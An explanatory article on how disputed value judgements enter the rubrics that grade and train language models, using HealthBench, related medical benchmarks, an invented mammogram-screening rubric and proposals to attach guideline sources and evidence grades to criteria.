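# Disputed value judgements in the rubrics that grade and train language models

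## How a rubric turns a judgement into a pass or a fail

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them to score their models' answers to open-ended questions. The grader, who may be a person or another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. Developers use the total to compare models and to train them, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

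Many criteria check plain facts, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug. Others set out what a good answer should do, which informed people sometimes disagree about. Doctors disagree, for instance, about the age at which women should start having mammograms. Once someone writes one side into a rubric, an answer either meets the criterion or fails it, and the points count the same as the points for a correct dose.

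### Grading without an answer key

Some tasks need no rubric because a program can compare the result of a calculation with the right number or run code against tests. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, recount how training on these automatic checks succeeded in mathematics and programming, and how that success exposed the lack of a similar check for other tasks. A question like "should I have a mammogram?" has no correct string to match and no test to run. For such questions, developers had mostly used overall marks or preferences, from people or from other models, but a mark of six out of ten doesn't show what the answer was missing.

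A rubric breaks the overall mark into separate criteria. Chen and colleagues say that rubric authors should put the criteria into words, organise them, keep them independent of each other, and write them so that different graders can reach the same result. In the finest-grained rubrics, which the survey calls atomic, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and the grader decides whether a response meets it rather than how well. According to the survey, this form suits instruction-following and factual accuracy where they can be checked objectively, item by item. The survey also describes rubrics whose criteria come from professional standards, such as legal statutes or financial guidelines. For these, the yes-or-no form is more of a convenience. It makes the points easy to add up, but it does not show whether the underlying question has a yes-or-no answer.

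### How HealthBench scores an answer

Much of the research on this problem in medicine starts from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 79 of the conversations for use in Japan, describes how HealthBench works and calls it the largest open resource of its type.

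Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians have written a rubric for that particular conversation. Every criterion has a text, a weight in points, and a label for the ability it concerns: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A positive weight goes with something desirable, a negative weight with an error or a danger. A judge, meaning a language model that does the grading, reads the reply and gives a verdict of met or not met on each criterion. The score for the conversation is then

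score = (points of all the criteria that the reply meets) ÷ (sum of all the positive points on offer)

A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Penalties reduce the numerator of the score but don't change the denominator, so a bad enough reply can score below 0. The model's overall result is the mean of its scores across all conversations. If that mean is below 0 it is raised to 0, and if it is above 1 it is lowered to 1.

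Under this formula, a criterion's effect on the score depends on the total points available. A seven-point criterion decides almost half of a conversation's score when the total is 15, but a tenth when it is 70. Even if a disputed criterion moves one conversation's score by 0.47, the mean over 5,000 conversations moves by less than 0.0001. Somebody who looks only at the ranking of models would never notice the change unless many criteria moved scores in the same direction.

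OpenAI's researchers checked the judge against people. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the data from that check, which comprised 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. The judge, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709. (F1 combines the share of true cases a grader catches with the share of its calls that are right; the macro version averages this over "met" and "not met", and 1 is perfect.) The judge agreed with physicians between 55% and 75% of the time, the same range in which physicians agreed with each other. The HealthBench team attributed the disagreement to several causes, including ambiguous criteria and conversations, and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and preferred communication style.

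This check has two limits that matter for disputed criteria. First, it covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations, and left out the many thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Most of the 34 are normative, meaning that they concern what an answer ought to do or how well it does it. Second, the graders judged only whether a reply met a criterion, not whether the criterion was right. A judge that always correctly identifies what a reply recommends will still give high marks to bad advice if the rubric's author asked for it.

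When a rubric serves for training, the arithmetic hardly changes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is a criterion, wₖ its weight and s the judge's score on it, 1 or 0 in the yes-or-no case. What does change is the averaging. Training acts on the scores of individual replies, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, rewards a reply for scoring above others that the model produced for the same prompt. A disputed criterion that disappears in a benchmark's mean can therefore decide which of two replies the training favours.

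### A worked example: a mammogram at 42

The following rubric and answers are invented. A 42-year-old woman at average risk of breast cancer asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. She does not mention where she lives. The rubric has three criteria:

- +7: recommends starting screening at 40
- +5: explains benefits and harms
- +3: asks about family history

Answer A advises her to start screening at 40 and explains the benefits and harms. It earns 12 of the 15 points, a score of 0.80. Answer B tells her that routine screening starts at 50 and explains the benefits and harms equally well. It earns 5 points, a score of 0.33. If a different physician had written the +7 criterion as "says that routine screening starts at 50" and the rest of the rubric had stayed the same, the same two answers would swap scores.

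Both physicians could point to an official page. The *Clinician Summary* from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer panel that reviews the evidence on preventive care, recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 49. The panel had previously advised women of that age to decide case by case. In Britain, according to the National Health Service's *When it's offered*, last reviewed in October 2025, women receive their first invitation between the ages of 50 and 53, so a woman of 42 in London will wait between eight and eleven years for hers. Further invitations follow every three years until a woman's 71st birthday.

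NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening* justifies the British starting age by saying that most breast cancers develop in women over 50, and adds that taking part is a choice. Breast Cancer Now's *Frequently asked questions about breast screening* adds that younger women more often have dense breasts, in which mammography finds cancer less reliably. American doctors know these facts too, and part of the difference lies in what a recommendation does in each country. The Los Angeles Times' *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026), an opinion piece by a specialist in maternal and infant health, explains that a grade of A or B from the Task Force obliges most private insurers to cover a service free of charge. For an American woman, "Start at 40" is therefore also information about what she can have without paying. In Britain, the starting age determines whom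 the health service invites.

American medical bodies also disagree among themselves about breast cancer screening. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, recommended mammograms every two years from age 50 to 74 in *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* (2026). For women in their forties it advised a conversation with a doctor, because false alarms, overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) and unnecessary treatment may outweigh an uncertain benefit. HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) adds that this conversation should cover the woman's values and preferences, and that a woman who then wants screening should get it every two years. The American College of Radiology's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward*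 (2026), published the same day as the physicians' guidance, urges a mammogram every year from age 40 and warns that the physicians' schedule could lead to up to 10,000 additional deaths a year.

So a criterion that names the Task Force's starting age already favours one side of a disagreement within the United States. It may also go out of date. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) records eight new members in September 2026, half the panel according to the Los Angeles Times piece. The same piece, from 20 October, still lists mammograms from 40 among the panel's recommendations, but notes that the panel had not met since March 2025. This doesn't mean that the advice is about to change, but a rubric's author who writes "start at 40" without a date leaves out information that later users will need.

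Another invented reply, Answer C, tells the woman that American and British bodies recommend different starting ages, explains the benefits and harms, and asks about her family history and where she lives. Many doctors would probably like it best. It earns 8 of 15 points, or 0.53, because it does not recommend starting at 40. It also earns 0.53 under the reversed rubric, so in both cases it scores lower than the answer that shares the opinion of the physician who wrote the rubric.

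### Where the judgement gets in

The starting age is the most visible opinion in this small rubric, but there are others. The table shows how the scores of Answers A and B change when an author makes one choice differently and keeps the rest.

| Choice by the rubric's author | Answer A (start at 40) | Answer B (routine from 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric as written | 12/15 = 0.80 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| Credits a start at 50 instead of 40 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
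| Leaves the starting age out | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Credits any stated starting age | 12/15 = 0.80 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Gives 2 points instead of 7 for a start at 40 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Takes off 7 points for a start at 50, with no credit for 40 | 5/8 = 0.63 | −2/8 = −0.25 |
| Counts criteria and ignores weights | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

A rubric's author first has to decide which criteria to include. Without a criterion on the starting age, A and B tie. This rubric has no criterion about cost or what the woman wants, so a reply that addresses them gains no points for doing so. Even the seemingly uncontroversial +3 for family history depends on whose guidance the author has in mind. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force applies its schedule equally to women whose mother or sister had breast cancer, and excludes only people at much higher risk, such as carriers of certain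 BRCA gene variants. For someone who follows that schedule, asking about family history is useful mainly because her answer might reveal one of these rarer cases.

The judge also has to interpret a criterion's wording. An answer that mentions the American advice without endorsing it may or may not "recommend" a start at 40. Shan and Shao point out that the phrasing and format of a criterion can shift the scores that a judge model gives. "Explains benefits and harms" combines two demands, so it is unclear whether a reply that covers only the benefits should pass. Hisada and colleagues report that when physicians reviewing the Japanese version of HealthBench objected to a criterion, it was mostly over its structure (a compound demand to split, a duplicate to remove), its medical accuracy, its wording or its weight.

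A threshold is a choice, though it looks like a fact because it is a number. Forty is a threshold, and so is the unwritten number of harms an answer must name to have "explained" them. One physician might accept an answer that names only false positives, while another would insist on overdiagnosis too. Medical societies also choose the readings at which one stage of high blood pressure ends and the next begins. In the Japanese adaptation, the physicians replaced the American Heart Association's stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension.

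The sign of a criterion can have a large effect on scores, even when the opinion and the number of points stay the same. An author who believes screening should start at 40 can award 7 points for saying so or deduct 7 points for giving 50 as the age. The reward adds 7 to the points on offer and the penalty does not, so the gap between A and B is 0.47 with the reward and 0.88 with the penalty.

Weights are hard to defend with evidence. No study shows that the starting age deserves 7 points and the explanation 5. Hisada and colleagues had a language model draft the Japanese criteria but told it not to change any weight or sign. Specialist physicians could then change the weights where they saw a clinical reason. Hisada and colleagues concluded that a model can reliably swap a drug name or an emergency number, but that changes to structure and weights need a specialist. This division of labour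 is sensible, but it means the weights rest on a specialist's opinion.

Last, somebody has to choose the rule that combines the verdicts. HealthBench adds up weighted points. Shan and Shao describe training methods that keep the verdicts as separate numbers, or that reduce them to a preference between two replies. A preference between A and B would discard the size of the gap, so cutting the weight on the starting age from 7 to 2 would make no difference, because A would still win. Lowering the weight of a doubtful criterion out of caution may therefore have no effect on training.

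### Contested is different from wrong

A contested criterion is one that competent, informed people would reject or reverse for reasons other than a mistake. A wrong criterion rests on a mistake, and its author would presumably withdraw it on seeing the evidence. Hisada and colleagues give an example of how such a mistake could arise. A HealthBench rubric penalised a statement about a cough syrup. If they had only changed the drug's name to that of a Japanese product, the rubric would have penalised an accurate statement about that product's ingredients. Anyone could confirm the mistake by checking the ingredients list. Evidence alone can't settle when a woman should start having mammograms, because the answer depends partly on how many false alarms one would accept to find one more cancer early.

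Errors of fact and differences in values are harder to separate in practice. The American College of Radiology calls the information behind the physicians' advice "outdated and hyperbolic", which amounts to an accusation of error rather than a difference in values. A criterion's status can also change over time. "Tells a woman in her forties that the Task Force leaves the decision to her and her doctor" used to report the panel's position correctly, but no longer does. Without the Task Force's name, the criterion would describe advice close to what the American College of Physicians recommended in 2026, which remains contested.

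### Ways to handle contested criteria

There are three main views on how to handle contested criteria. The first is that criteria written by qualified experts are objective enough to use as they are, and that the remaining disputes are too small to undermine the result. The second is that each criterion should include a record of its author, source, date, jurisdiction and strength of evidence, so that a criterion such as "start at 40" counts only where that guidance applies. The third is that the score should reflect disagreement among competent graders instead of forcing a single verdict. A developer could also simply leave contested criteria out of the score, especially when using it to train a model.

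## The view that expert-written criteria are objective enough

People who accept expert-written rubrics as they are claim that these rubrics are a better standard than the alternatives, and that their errors are few and visible enough to tolerate. They can hold this view without believing that every criterion is beyond dispute.

One argument for this view is that anyone can inspect and correct a written criterion, unlike an overall preference score. For example, the physicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan could split, reword or reweight the criteria they thought defective.

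Another argument is that people already rely on the judgement of a single doctor or lawyer without requiring the whole profession to agree. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". He also praised the breadth of the group behind them, whose physicians come from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The comparison with a consultation is limited, because a patient usually sees a doctor who practises in the same country and can ask for a second opinion, while a criterion scores every answer in the same way, whoever reads it.

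Defenders also argue that people agree more easily about small questions than about whole answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics could train a model as well as grade one. The team, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini the science ones, each working from the question and the reference answer. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average came out at 7.5. Each criterion belonged to one of four categories:

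- Essential: a critical fact or safety check
- Important: key reasoning or completeness
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth
- Pitfall: a common mistake or omission

The expertise in these criteria came from reference answers written by experts or stronger models; no physician wrote the criteria themselves. One question in the medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then calls about 150 "a prudent approach". The rubric makes recommending about 150 an Essential criterion, the same category as using the correct formula, although choosing the lower dose is a judgement about risk.

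Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines them:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Essential criteria weigh 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. An otherwise perfect answer that recommends a different bicarbonate dose therefore loses about 0.19. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria with their category labels and returns a single mark from 1 to 10.

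The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, the team trained the same model on two rewards without rubrics. One was a Likert score from 1 to 10, and the other was the same kind of score from a judge that could also see the reference answer.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the plain mark, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Its lead over the reference-based mark was smaller. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

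In another experiment, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' rubrics directly with model-written ones.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
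| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' study, physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones performed about equally well. Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer beat the reference-based score by only 0.3 points. The researchers call even that lead significant, but they give no margin of error for it.

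The HealthBench scores show how well a trained model satisfies other criteria from the same group of physicians. If those physicians share a debatable habit, a model that picks it up will score higher. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have settled answers, but for the same reason it can't test a contested criterion. The team also checked whether rubrics help a judge model pick the better of two answers. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model degrade each one, and kept only the versions that were "objectively worse" on manual screening. Rubrics helped judge models of every size, especially small ones. But this method leaves out any pair that two good physicians would disagree on.

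Authors struggle to justify giving a criterion seven points rather than five, but the exact weights may matter less than that suggests, at least on average. Removing the category labels changed the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the Pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Implicit aggregation performed best, but the judge returns only one mark, so nobody can see which criteria it counted or how heavily. The method therefore gives up part of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive.

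### Bringing physicians back in

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, criticise the medical set in *Rubrics as Rewards* for relying on exam-style questions without real-world physician expertise. They started from 7,034 medical questions people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria that fitted the majority's choice, one physician suggested corrections, and a second audited them. A rubric passed only when both physicians agreed. They agreed in the first round for 75.3% of questions and by the third round for all of them.

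The work took 632 hours of physicians' time and cost about $15,000. Training a small open model on the resulting rubrics raised its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%. Lyu and colleagues then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, which a model can use to write criteria for new questions without a physician writing each one.

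These figures allow a rough check on the claim about small questions. The three physicians agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. In HealthBench, where physicians judged one criterion at a time, Borgohain and Mariathas found no disagreement in 77.5% of cases. More of that agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of the verdicts were "met". Two graders who gave "met" at random that often would match about 65% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people choosing at random between a pair of answers. After correcting for chance, the physicians judging single criteria agreed no more than those judging whole answers. The questions and the physicians differed between the projects, so this comparison weakens the apparent support for the claim but doesn't refute it.

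The 75.3% acceptance rate doesn't settle whether the criteria are objective enough either, because the second physician checked a draft rather than writing one independently. On about 3,150 questions, one physician in three had preferred the other answer, and the finished rubrics don't record that preference.

### HealthBench's consensus filter

To guard against eccentric criteria, OpenAI's researchers used 34 consensus criteria, each endorsed by a majority of physicians. These cover general conduct, such as asking for missing context, referring emergencies and hedging when the facts are uncertain. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the resulting subset, HealthBench Consensus, as the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion.

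A majority vote works well against a criterion that only its author believes in, but less well when the profession is divided. Suppose 60 of 100 American doctors would tell a woman to start mammograms at 40. The criterion "Recommends starting at 40" passes, and the other 40 doctors have no effect on the score. The result also depends on which doctors vote, since a hundred British doctors would probably reject the same criterion.

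The filter also does not cover the more than 48,000 criteria written for individual conversations. These are more likely to specify a starting age or a choice of drug than criteria general enough to use in hundreds of conversations. Another 1,329 conversations have no positive consensus criterion. Physicians may also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion that passed the filter. They did so in 22.5% of cases, all of which involved the 34 endorsed criteria.

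### ClinConsensus and the doctors who scored 34%

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, had physicians in China write the criteria and set the pass mark. Their team at Alibaba built a benchmark of 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. In total, 141 physicians worked on the cases, and each case had a physician reviewer who had not written it.

To decide how many criteria a respectable answer should meet, the team sampled 285 cases and asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer them. A separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the doctors' answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 10. An answer that meets fewer gets nothing, and one that meets s criteria, where s is at least 10, gets

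credit = (s − 9) ÷ 21

Under this rule, the first nine criteria that an answer meets earn nothing. Meeting 10 criteria earns 4.8% of full credit, meeting 15 earns 28.6% and meeting 30 earns 100%. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models tested, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9%, mainly because the first nine didn't count.

When physicians graded the 11 models' answers to 250 cases, they marked between 51% and 54% of the criteria as met. The doctors' own answers, on a different sample of cases, had met 34%. Doctors write briefly and leave things implicit, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, physicians wrote these criteria, and other physicians answering the same questions failed to meet most of them. This makes it hard to argue that the criteria are just a written version of the standard patients already rely on.

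The calibration also leaves the criteria themselves unchanged. A developer learns from it how many criteria a good answer should meet, but a contested criterion still counts as much as a sound one. An answer can miss 20 of the 30 criteria and still earn credit, which offers some protection. But if it has met nine, a single disputed verdict decides whether it earns any credit.

Two separate groups of physicians agreed reasonably well when they graded the same answers. The macro F1 between them averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model. In the low-agreement cases that Zheng and colleagues examined, the groups often differed over whether general advice satisfied a criterion calling for specific instructions.

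ClinConsensus is more open than HealthBench about whose medical standards it applies. Its authors worked from a bank of 73 general criteria, one of which ranks sources: Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian, then pan-Asian, then broader international guidance. An answer that relies on a lower-ranked source should explain why. Another criterion discourages recommending drugs that China's regulator has not approved. Zheng and colleagues say that anyone using the benchmark in another health system would have to revalidate it, so their claim to objectivity, even if correct, applies only to Chinese practice.

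### OpenEvidence and the email header

In June 2026, Nature Medicine published a study in which researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that three general-purpose models outperformed two specialist tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

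Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes OpenEvidence's reply on LinkedIn, which said that HealthBench scores answers "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". The company gave the example of its tool scoring 20% worse for omitting a particular email header. It also alleged that the models had seen the benchmark questions before.

OpenEvidence had a lot to lose from the comparison, which had just ranked its product below general-purpose rivals. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company is valued at $17 billion. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company also accused the researchers of an undisclosed interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal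 and institution required.

Kucharski, an epidemiologist, says he can't judge the claims about private events, but he finds that the peer reviewers had raised serious concerns about the benchmarks. He also points out that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam, and wonders whether anyone would have called that exam unrepresentative if the tool had done badly on it.

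The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) supports part of the complaint. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge and one of the leading models, and thought this would favour OpenAI's models on subjective matters like communication and handling uncertainty. Another noted that each rubric reflected only a few physicians' opinions, and asked whether the communication criteria were fair to tools built for professionals rather than patients. OpenEvidence also quoted a reviewer's remark that the results lacked "epistemic grounding", but in the file that remark is about models having seen the questions in training, not about style.

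In response, the researchers replaced the single OpenAI judge with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added a test without HealthBench's rubrics, using a sample of 100 queries that clinicians had put to a chatbot at NYU Langone. Twelve American physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate.

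The general models therefore kept their lead without HealthBench's criteria, so an arbitrary email header can't explain the whole result. Style may still have widened the gap on HealthBench. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but GPT led OpenEvidence by a quarter of HealthBench's 0-to-100 scale and by only a tenth of the physicians' 1-to-4 scale.

Presentation also counted in the new test. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. But Spichak interviewed a paediatrician who gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because its layout suits clinicians. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that overall ratings would favour the general models because they are more fluent and conversational. The 12 physicians agreed only weakly when rating individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha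 was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but all of them ranked the general models above the specialist tools overall. Spichak also reports a later preprint in which OpenEvidence came out ahead, but the company had helped design and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers.

To show that HealthBench's scores depend "largely" on style, someone would have to count the stylistic criteria and rescore the models without them. One email header isn't enough evidence. Anyone can try this test, because OpenAI published the criteria. The header might be a fair requirement if the user had asked for a draft email. If it isn't fair, the benchmark's maintainers could delete it. The clarity score of 2.84 is harder to challenge, because it doesn't record what the physicians disliked.

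## The view that each criterion should carry its source

One public HealthBench criterion asks for an email header, but its text, weight and label don't show whether it came from a guideline, a hospital's custom or one physician's taste. People who hold this view want every criterion to come with a record of its origins, or provenance, so that a developer could check it, update it, or switch it off where it doesn't apply.

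### A proposal for HealthBench

*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) objects that HealthBench relies on expert opinion rather than on stronger clinical evidence. An expert's criterion may reflect how doctors practise in one region, or only how that expert practises, yet the benchmark applies it to every model. Biases in automated grading may add to the problem. Mutisya and colleagues worry most about low- and middle-income countries, because HealthBench includes little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines. For example, a criterion that rewards ordering an MRI scan penalises an answer that would be more useful in a clinic with no scanner.

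They propose to tie rewards to clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations on care that professional societies and health authorities issue. They would keep the guidelines under version control to record every change. The mammogram rubric can illustrate the plan's three parts.

The first is to link each criterion to a guideline. A developer would attach the passage that supports "start at 40", along with the guideline's version. When the issuer revises the guideline, the developer can look up every criterion that depends on the old passage. A criterion with no passage behind it also becomes easy to spot. (The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench already keeps logs of its revisions.)

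Next, each criterion's points would depend on the quality of its evidence, as rated by a system called GRADE. Suppose a criterion with moderately certain evidence keeps three quarters of its points. The criterion on starting age then falls from 7 points to 5.25, Answer A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and Answer B's rises from 0.33 to 0.38. The change may not affect training, just as it wouldn't if only the preference between two answers counted. Standard GRPO scales the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so if A and B are the only answers, A gets +1 and B gets −1 with either weight. The lower weight matters only in groups whose answers also differ in other ways.

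The last part is a set of rules that override a criterion in certain contexts. For instance, a rule might override "Start at 40" when the user says she lives in London. Somebody has to write these rules, and they work only if the conversation reveals the context.

The paper proposes keeping HealthBench's transparency and the physicians' involvement, and adding feedback from what later happens to patients. It reports no experiment, and whether a model trained this way would give better advice remains to be tested.

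### GRADE's two ratings

Guideline panels use GRADE to make two separate ratings, one of which is the certainty of the evidence, rated high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other, give imprecise estimates or involve different patients from the ones in question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

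The other rating is the strength of the recommendation, which is either strong or weak (some panels say "conditional" instead of "weak"). To decide, the panel weighs benefits against harms and considers how certain the evidence is, how much patients care about each outcome, and often the cost. The panel makes a strong recommendation when it expects nearly all informed patients to want the treatment, and a weak one when it expects a substantial number to decline.

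The second rating therefore can't avoid value judgements. Even if trials had established beyond doubt that screening 1,000 women through their forties prevents one death and causes 500 false alarms, the panel would still have to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. Two panels could accept the same figures and make opposite recommendations. The American College of Physicians and the American College of Radiology disagree partly for this reason.

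This makes it hard to choose which rating should set a criterion's weight. If the strength of the recommendation sets it, the panel's values affect the score. Using the certainty of the evidence avoids that but can undervalue vital advice. For example, guidelines strongly recommend adrenaline for anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, but the evidence has low certainty because a trial that withheld it would be unethical. A rubric weighted by certainty would give few points for recommending adrenaline.

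Weak recommendations also fit badly into a yes-or-no criterion. If a panel weakly recommends screening, it expects informed women to make different choices from one another. The criterion "presents screening as an option and asks what matters to her" would reflect that expectation, which "recommends screening" leaves out.

### The mammogram criterion, split in two

With provenance fields, the disputed seven-point criterion becomes two criteria, each with a condition. The two policies are real, although the rubric is still invented.

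| Field | American criterion | British criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Recommends starting screening at 40 | Says that routine screening starts at 50 |
| Points | +7 | +7 |
| Issuer | U.S. Preventive Services Task Force | National Health Service |
| Year | 2024 | 2025 (last review of the page) |
| Jurisdiction | United States | Britain |
| Grade | B | None; the age is an invitation policy |
| Applies if | The user lives in the United States | The user lives in Britain |

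The Task Force has its own letter grades. A B means that the panel is at least moderately certain of a worthwhile net benefit, a judgement that requires weighing harms against gains. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), which collects graded medical claims to test language models, similarly divides the Task Force's recommendations, with a separate claim for each group of patients when a topic's grades differ between groups.

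If a criterion drops out of the calculation whenever its condition isn't met, the three answers from the earlier example score as follows.

| What the user has said | Answer A (start at 40) | Answer B (routine from 50) | Answer C (explains that countries differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in the United States | 12/15 = 0.80 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| She lives in Britain | 5/15 = 0.33 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
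| Nothing about where she lives | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

The woman in the example didn't say where she lives, so the last row applies to her. Answer C now gets full marks, and A and B tie.

The improvement comes from the condition that limits which users each criterion applies to. A source note that isn't used in scoring doesn't change any scores. If the developer filled in all the fields but applied both criteria to every user, an answer would still have to recommend both 40 and 50 to get full marks.

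The jurisdiction field also doesn't help when two bodies in the same country disagree. Suppose the developer adds a third seven-point criterion, "leaves the decision to a woman in her forties and her doctor", and gives its source as the American College of Physicians, 2026, United States. Both American criteria now apply to an American user. An answer that satisfies every criterion except one of these two earns 15 of 22 points, or 0.68, and can hardly score higher without contradicting itself. Recording the sources makes the conflict visible, but the developer must still choose to accept either recommendation, rank the two bodies, or drop both criteria.

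### Criteria that start from a guideline

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, generate the criteria from a guideline in the first place. Their team, at Peking University People's Hospital and the technology company Ant Group, started with an American guideline on non-small cell lung cancer from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. They collected the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and the papers cited in turn, then froze the collection. Software wrote questions from this material. For each question, a language model then produced a rubric in five steps:

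1. It restated the question in terms of the patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
2. It searched the frozen collection, taking guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies.
3. If it found too little, it broadened the search, and it recorded any conflicts between sources.
4. It summarised the evidence and rated its certainty along GRADE's lines.
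5. It extracted the criteria, sorted them by importance and attached the citations.

Criteria for desirable content are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. Errors range from irrelevance to critical danger, and a single critical error reduces the question's score to zero. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

Chen and colleagues found that the automated results agreed with the judgements of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.77. The paper's abstract presents these figures as support for the quality of the questions, but its methods section attributes them to the automated judge. If the methods section is right, they show that the judge can tell whether an answer meets a criterion. In other checks, a model sorted the questions by difficulty with over 95% accuracy, and clinicians preferred more than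 half of the generated questions to human-written ones. None of these checks had clinicians assess whether the criteria were right, and according to the paper, people still need to validate the generated rubrics.

GAPS also leaves room for opinion. The guideline may support a statement without showing whether it is a must-have or a nice-to-have, so the model's output determines which it is. The software discards cases where the collected evidence doesn't support a decision, which removes some of the questions on which doctors have most reason to differ. An answer loses points for recommending a second-line treatment when a first-line one is indicated, but the guideline defines what counts as first-line. The benchmark uses an American guideline, although the team works in Beijing. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) takes a similar approach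 using BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians.

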